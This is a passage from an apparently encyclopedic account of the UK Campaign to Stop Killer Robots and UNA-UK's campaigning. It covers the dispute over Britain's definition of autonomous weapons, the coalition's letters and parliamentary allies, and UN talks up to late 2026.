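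UNA-UK and Article 36 had challenged the definition in November 2017. In a letter reproduced in Article 36's *UK urged to show leadership on defining global standard for control over* (2017), they told the Foreign Secretary, Boris Johnson, that Britain was "effectively giving a green light" to weapons with too much autonomy. The government denied this a month later, in the letter where it described autonomous weapons as very likely illegal already. But it was using "LAWS" in its own narrow sense, so its assurance settled nothing about weapons like the Harop.

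The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sided with the campaigners on 16 April 2018. It found the British definition "clearly out of step" with most other governments' definitions, and said that this limited Britain's part in international debates and hampered agreement on a common definition. The United States, Norway and France based their definitions on the level of human involvement instead, Army Technology reported. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree on new wording within eight months.

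On 28 June the government refused in its formal response to the committee, *AI in the UK* (2018), saying that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition" and that the CCW's experts had yet to agree on one. Donaldson and colleagues called the position "incoherent at best", because a defence minister, Mark Lancaster, had told Parliament that the task was to reach an internationally agreed definition. The government could reasonably wait for the CCW before adopting a new definition, but keeping the old one was harder to justify when a parliamentary committee had just identified it as an obstacle to agreement.

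McKendrick offered a better defence of the British wording, arguing that because machines have no moral agency, understanding higher intent is the minimum standard a machine must meet before anyone could consider handing it responsibility. That may be right, but governments also need rules for weapons that fall well short of this standard and can still choose what to attack.

### The April letter and the appeal to supporters

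Donaldson signed the campaign's next letter to Johnson, on 9 April 2018, as Head of Campaigns. The 12 signatories included academics, NGOs and the heads of several technology companies. They appealed to Prime Minister Theresa May's promise at Davos that January that Britain would lead on "ethical AI". Without limits on AI in weapons, they argued, it would be hard to say in principle what else AI should not do. They asked Britain to use that week's CCW meeting to commit to meaningful human control and help other states agree on how to achieve it. Article 36's *Tech companies and civil society urge UK to take action to prohibit* (2018) contains the full text.

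The government replied in May, according to UNA-UK's *UK must adopt cooperative approach to stop development of killer robots*. It repeated that weapons needed human oversight and that existing law was sufficient, and it did not commit to working for a ban. The campaign had widened its support by recruiting technology companies, but the government's answer had not changed.

The September briefing therefore asked UNA-UK's members, supporters and local associations to contact their MPs and ask them to urge the government to join the states supporting a ban. It also gave ministers some credit for a working paper that Britain had circulated at the August meeting, on the elements of human control that weapons require. The briefing said the paper might signal a softening of Britain's position.

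There was little sign of a ban in autumn 2018. In the House of Lords on 19 November, Lord Browne complained that the CCW's experts had agreed only to another year of discussion, and that the government was still waiting for them. The speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018).

### Which claims have dated

The briefing's description of autonomous weapons as a coming threat is now out of date. ICRC (2026) describes them as in use and warns that militaries are loosening the limits on where they can be used and against which targets. It calls on states to agree urgently on binding prohibitions and restrictions.

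The count of 26 states supporting a ban is also old. According to UNA-UK, more than 90 states supported an international treaty by October 2023. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a treaty can regulate some weapons and ban others.

The Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine, and in 2022 the government adopted a policy that weapons need "context-appropriate human involvement". The argument over definitions continued after both changes, and the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* quotes a later committee's complaint that Britain had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon.

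## The UK Stop Killer Robots coalition and its coordinators

Donaldson had been signing joint letters with other British campaigners since at least April 2018. By 2020 their groups had a formal coalition, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with its own coordinator. The coalition had 15 member organisations in August 2020, according to Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020), and 16 in October, according to Healy's *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches universities campaign*.

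Ten organisations signed the coalition's letter to the Defence Secretary in November 2020, including long-established peace groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the human rights group Amnesty, and specialist groups such as Article 36 and Drone Wars UK. Student representatives from six universities also signed.

A steering committee spoke for the group. In December 2021, people from Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars, UNA-UK and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) signed on its behalf. The coordinator ran the daily work, and UNA-UK hosted the post.

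### Who held the post

The dated documents name Maiara Folly as coordinator. Folly signed the letter of 20 November 2020 as coordinator, and Donaldson signed it as UNA-UK's Head of Campaigns (UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2020). *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2021), a briefing from April 2021, also lists Folly as coordinator. Donaldson next appears in *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2021), dated 3 December, as UNA-UK's signatory for the steering committee.

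None of these documents, nor UNA-UK's articles about the coalition, describes Donaldson as the coordinator. However, they name nobody in the post between April 2021 and February 2024. UNA-UK advertised the post in February 2024 and referred to "previous coordinators" over the preceding four years. Donaldson may therefore have held it briefly or informally, but there is no evidence that he did.

Donaldson could easily be mistaken for the coordinator because he ran campaigns for UNA-UK. The organisation usually said that it "hosts" or "provides" the coordinator, but it described itself "as coordinator of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" when it welcomed a new House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. Donaldson had also been the postal contact for the British campaigners' letter in 2015, years before the coordinator's post appears in the record.

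Mary Wareham coordinated the global coalition from 2012 until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* later described Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing director, as the global coalition's coordinator.

### What the coordinator did

UNA-UK's *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is recruiting a Coalition Coordinator* (26 February 2024) gives the best description of the job. It was published after Donaldson had left UNA-UK, so the duties may have been different in Folly's time.

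The coordinator would convene the coalition's monthly meetings, keep its records and follow the work of two groups, one on politics and one on technology. Outside the coalition, they would build relationships with the main parties, organise lobbying, brief members on developments at the UN, and handle events, press work and social media. They would also report to funders and recruit member organisations. UNA-UK said the coalition was short of technology workers, academics and groups that suffer discrimination through AI.

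The post was a part-time consultancy with a fee of £16,800 for at least 48 days' work in 2024, or at most £350 a day. The advertisement also said the work would average roughly two days a week, but from April to December that comes to about 78 days, which would reduce the fee to around £215 a day. Funding from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a Quaker foundation, made the post possible, and any extension depended on performance and further funding.

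UNA-UK would hire the consultant, but the interviewers came from UNA-UK, WILPF and Drone Wars. The host therefore did not choose the coordinator alone.

### The letters and the Ministry of Defence's reply

The November 2020 letter consisted mostly of detailed questions. The coalition welcomed the government's statement to the CCW that human control was central to the issue, but worried that the government was thinking mainly about control during research and development. The coalition wanted battlefield rules, including limits on where and how long a weapon operates and what it may target. It also asked for evidence that automating parts of the targeting process would bring the "humanitarian benefits" the government expected.

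The letter then cited General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the armed forces, who had told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. The coalition thought this conflicted with Britain's stated policy of not developing fully autonomous weapons and asked whether the policy had changed. The question was fair, but Carter had not said that the robots would choose their own targets.

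The ministry's reply calling a treaty that hampered legitimate technology "counterproductive" was almost certainly to this letter. UNA-UK's article about the reply is undated but mentions CCW talks planned for November 2021, so the reply cannot have been to the letter sent that December. The match is imperfect, because UNA-UK says the campaigners had urged the government to support a treaty, whereas the November letter said only that new rules were necessary and that the campaign would help states prepare to negotiate them.

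The ministry argued that new technology could help armed forces obey the law and so protect civilians. It promised that British weapons would "always be under human control" and said the CCW was the right place for the discussion. UNA-UK asked it to publish any research on how a treaty would affect technology that protects civilians. It also urged the government to plan for the CCW's failure. It pointed out that governments had negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside that body, and that Britain had joined both despite objecting to the move at first. These precedents were a good answer to the ministry's preference for the CCW, but they did not show that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain them.

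The December 2021 letter, which Donaldson signed, was more direct. It asked Britain to support a treaty at the CCW's review conference that month, and to work with other countries on one whatever the conference decided. By the coalition's count, 69 states already wanted new law. The letter also described the coalition's contacts with universities, technology workers and investors, and welcomed the coalition's "productive relationship" with officials.

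### The briefing on the Integrated Review

Between the two letters, the government published the Integrated Review, its 2021 security strategy, and an accompanying defence paper. In them it promised at least £6.6 billion for military research and development over four years, and more than £2 billion for a combat air programme that would include swarming drones. In an April 2021 briefing, the coalition said that a "boom in spending on military AI" was happening in an "ethical vacuum". This was an overstatement, because the £6.6 billion covered defence research of every kind, and the coalition welcomed the government's stated interest in legal and ethical standards in the same briefing. But the review did not commit Britain to new arms control rules, which was the coalition's main complaint.

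Donaldson's 2018 paper had left negotiators to work out which weapons to ban. The coalition's briefing now proposed a treaty covering every weapon that, after a person activates it, applies force to a target on the basis of sensor data. The treaty would ban those that target people and those that nobody can meaningfully control. The rest would be lawful, provided their users met specific duties to keep control.

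The briefing's proposal deals with much of the difficulty over older defensive systems such as Phalanx. The treaty would cover them, but armed forces could keep them if they controlled them properly. Negotiators would still have to decide how much control is enough. The briefing also made the proposal less clear by continuing to call for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". It names no authors, so Donaldson's share in it is unknown.

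The coalition also campaigned in universities, where it feared that civilian research might end up in weapons. This campaign began in September 2020 with students from 12 universities, who were to press their institutions to sign a pledge not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Moyes told the students that the same research on recognising objects can serve a driverless car or a targeting system.

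### Allies in Parliament

In summer 2021 the coalition set up an informal group of parliamentarians and sent them briefings and invitations. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names ten members, including Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee that criticised Britain's definition in 2018, and Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary. Members did not have to commit to supporting a treaty, which probably made recruitment easier, but only one of the ten, Baroness Hodgson, was from the governing Conservative Party.

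In the Lords on 1 November 2021, Clement-Jones asked the government about autonomous weapons, and Labour and Liberal Democrat spokespeople asked it to promise that a human would always take part in decisions to use lethal force. The defence minister, Baroness Goldie, said only that Britain did not use lethal force "without context appropriate human involvement". Three weeks later, Browne proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill requiring the government to review the implications of AI in weapons. Speakers used the coalition's analysis to challenge Goldie's wording. The amendment did not pass, but the minister agreed to talk to parliamentarians and civil society.

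UNA-UK counted more than 20 parliamentary questions, ten oral interventions and three related events over about two years. In December 2022 a Lords committee chose AI in weapon systems from 20 proposals as a subject for a special inquiry, which the coalition's allies had wanted.

### What changed in the government's position

The government changed how it described human control but kept refusing a treaty.

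| Date | On human control | On a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2021 | Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them" | Existing law is enough |
| Reply to the coalition, before November 2021 | Weapons "will always be under human control" | One that hampers legitimate technology would be "counterproductive" |
| 1 November 2021 | Britain does not use lethal force "without context appropriate human involvement" | No support |
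| June 2022 | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement are unacceptable | No new law proposed; the CCW is the main forum |
| August–September 2022 | People can exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance | It "would have to ban undefined systems" |

UNA-UK's *Government refuses to rule out development of lethal autonomous weapons* argued that Goldie's wording was less reassuring than the old one, since the government could decide that some contexts required no human involvement. The new wording is indeed weaker on its face, but the old promise offered less reassurance than it seemed to, because the Ministry of Defence's old definition covered no existing weapon. The new wording is vague but can apply to real weapons.

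In June 2022, the government put the phrase "context appropriate human involvement" into a written policy alongside its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. In their statement, Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, coalition members welcomed the end of the old definition of autonomous weapons, which they called "sci-fi-esque", but objected that the new phrase could mean almost anything. The policy did not mention limits on how long or over what area a weapon may operate, or require users to understand what will trigger an attack. It also did not state a position on whether machines may target people.

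Allies in Parliament followed up with nine written questions. The government said that international humanitarian law already provided a framework, and that a treaty could harm legitimate research because states had not agreed on what it would ban. UNA-UK replied that agreeing on definitions is what negotiations are for, which is a strong answer. It also accused ministers of inconsistency, since they wanted a new law on autonomous ships to help innovation. That comparison is weaker, because a law that lets companies operate autonomous ships opens a market, while a weapons treaty would close part of one.

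The coalition's members said that parliamentarians' work and pressure from civil society appeared "to have played a role" in making the government explain itself more fully. The parliamentary record supports this modest claim, since ministers had to answer repeated questions, some of them based on the coalition's analysis. The coalition cannot take all the credit, because Browne and Clement-Jones had taken up the subject before it existed.

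There is much less reason to think that the coalition produced the new policy. The ministry was already writing an AI strategy and would have needed to address weapons in it. The old definition had drawn criticism in Parliament since 2018. Goldie's formula was not what the campaigners had asked for, and they protested when they heard it.

Two British decisions at the UN did match the coalition's requests. In October 2022 Britain joined 69 other states in a statement on autonomous weapons that Austria had coordinated. UNA-UK's *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action* reports that campaigners had asked Britain to join. A year later they asked the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, to support the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, and Britain voted for it. There is no evidence of why ministers agreed in either case. Both requests were fairly easy to grant,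 because neither the statement nor the resolution committed Britain to negotiating a treaty.

### The position in late 2026

The coalition continued its parliamentary work after Donaldson left UNA-UK in 2023. At a roundtable on 4 February 2025, Alexi Drew of the ICRC said that the gap lay in how states interpret the law, and that this had led to permissive uses of autonomous weapons. Her argument is more careful than saying that the law is missing, and it answers the government's claim that existing law is enough. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, warned against waiting for Russia and China, and panellists discussed negotiating outside the UN. In its account of the meeting, UNA-UK reported "early signs" that Britain's position was shifting.

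Those hopes rested on Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, who had told the UN in September 2024 that armed forces were using AI "without agreed rules". Panellists at a second roundtable, held after the government's 2025 defence review, were less hopeful. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, explained that software on board a weapon and computers elsewhere can share a single decision, which makes it hard to say where autonomy begins. The panellists agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control. Andy Bailey spoke for the UK campaign, but it is unclear from UNA-UK's account whether he was the campaign's coordinator.

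In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, said that the CCW's draft text was ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* found this hard to reconcile with Britain's claim that the CCW was the best place to make progress. In May, Britain had helped to lead a statement making that claim, which Article 36 saw as an attempt to keep the subject out of New York. The criticism is fair, because a government that insists on one forum should explain why it won't negotiate there.

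A change of prime minister in 2026 brought no clear change of policy. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI". When an MP asked that month how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office listed UN discussions, a programme on responsible military AI and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

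Two days later, 50 states called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding text. Britain did not back them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarised a report in The Guardian. On 16 October, Bailey had started a petition, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, asking Britain to support a treaty. By early November it had 212 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response.

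The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November and agreed on the 21st to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules but did not succeed. Activists accused Russia, the United States and other military powers of blocking stronger language.

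Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the global Stop Killer Robots campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable, because governments have agreed to work on a text after more than a decade of discussion, but any one of them can still block it under the CCW's consensus rule. Britain can take part in the drafting without dropping its objection to a treaty.
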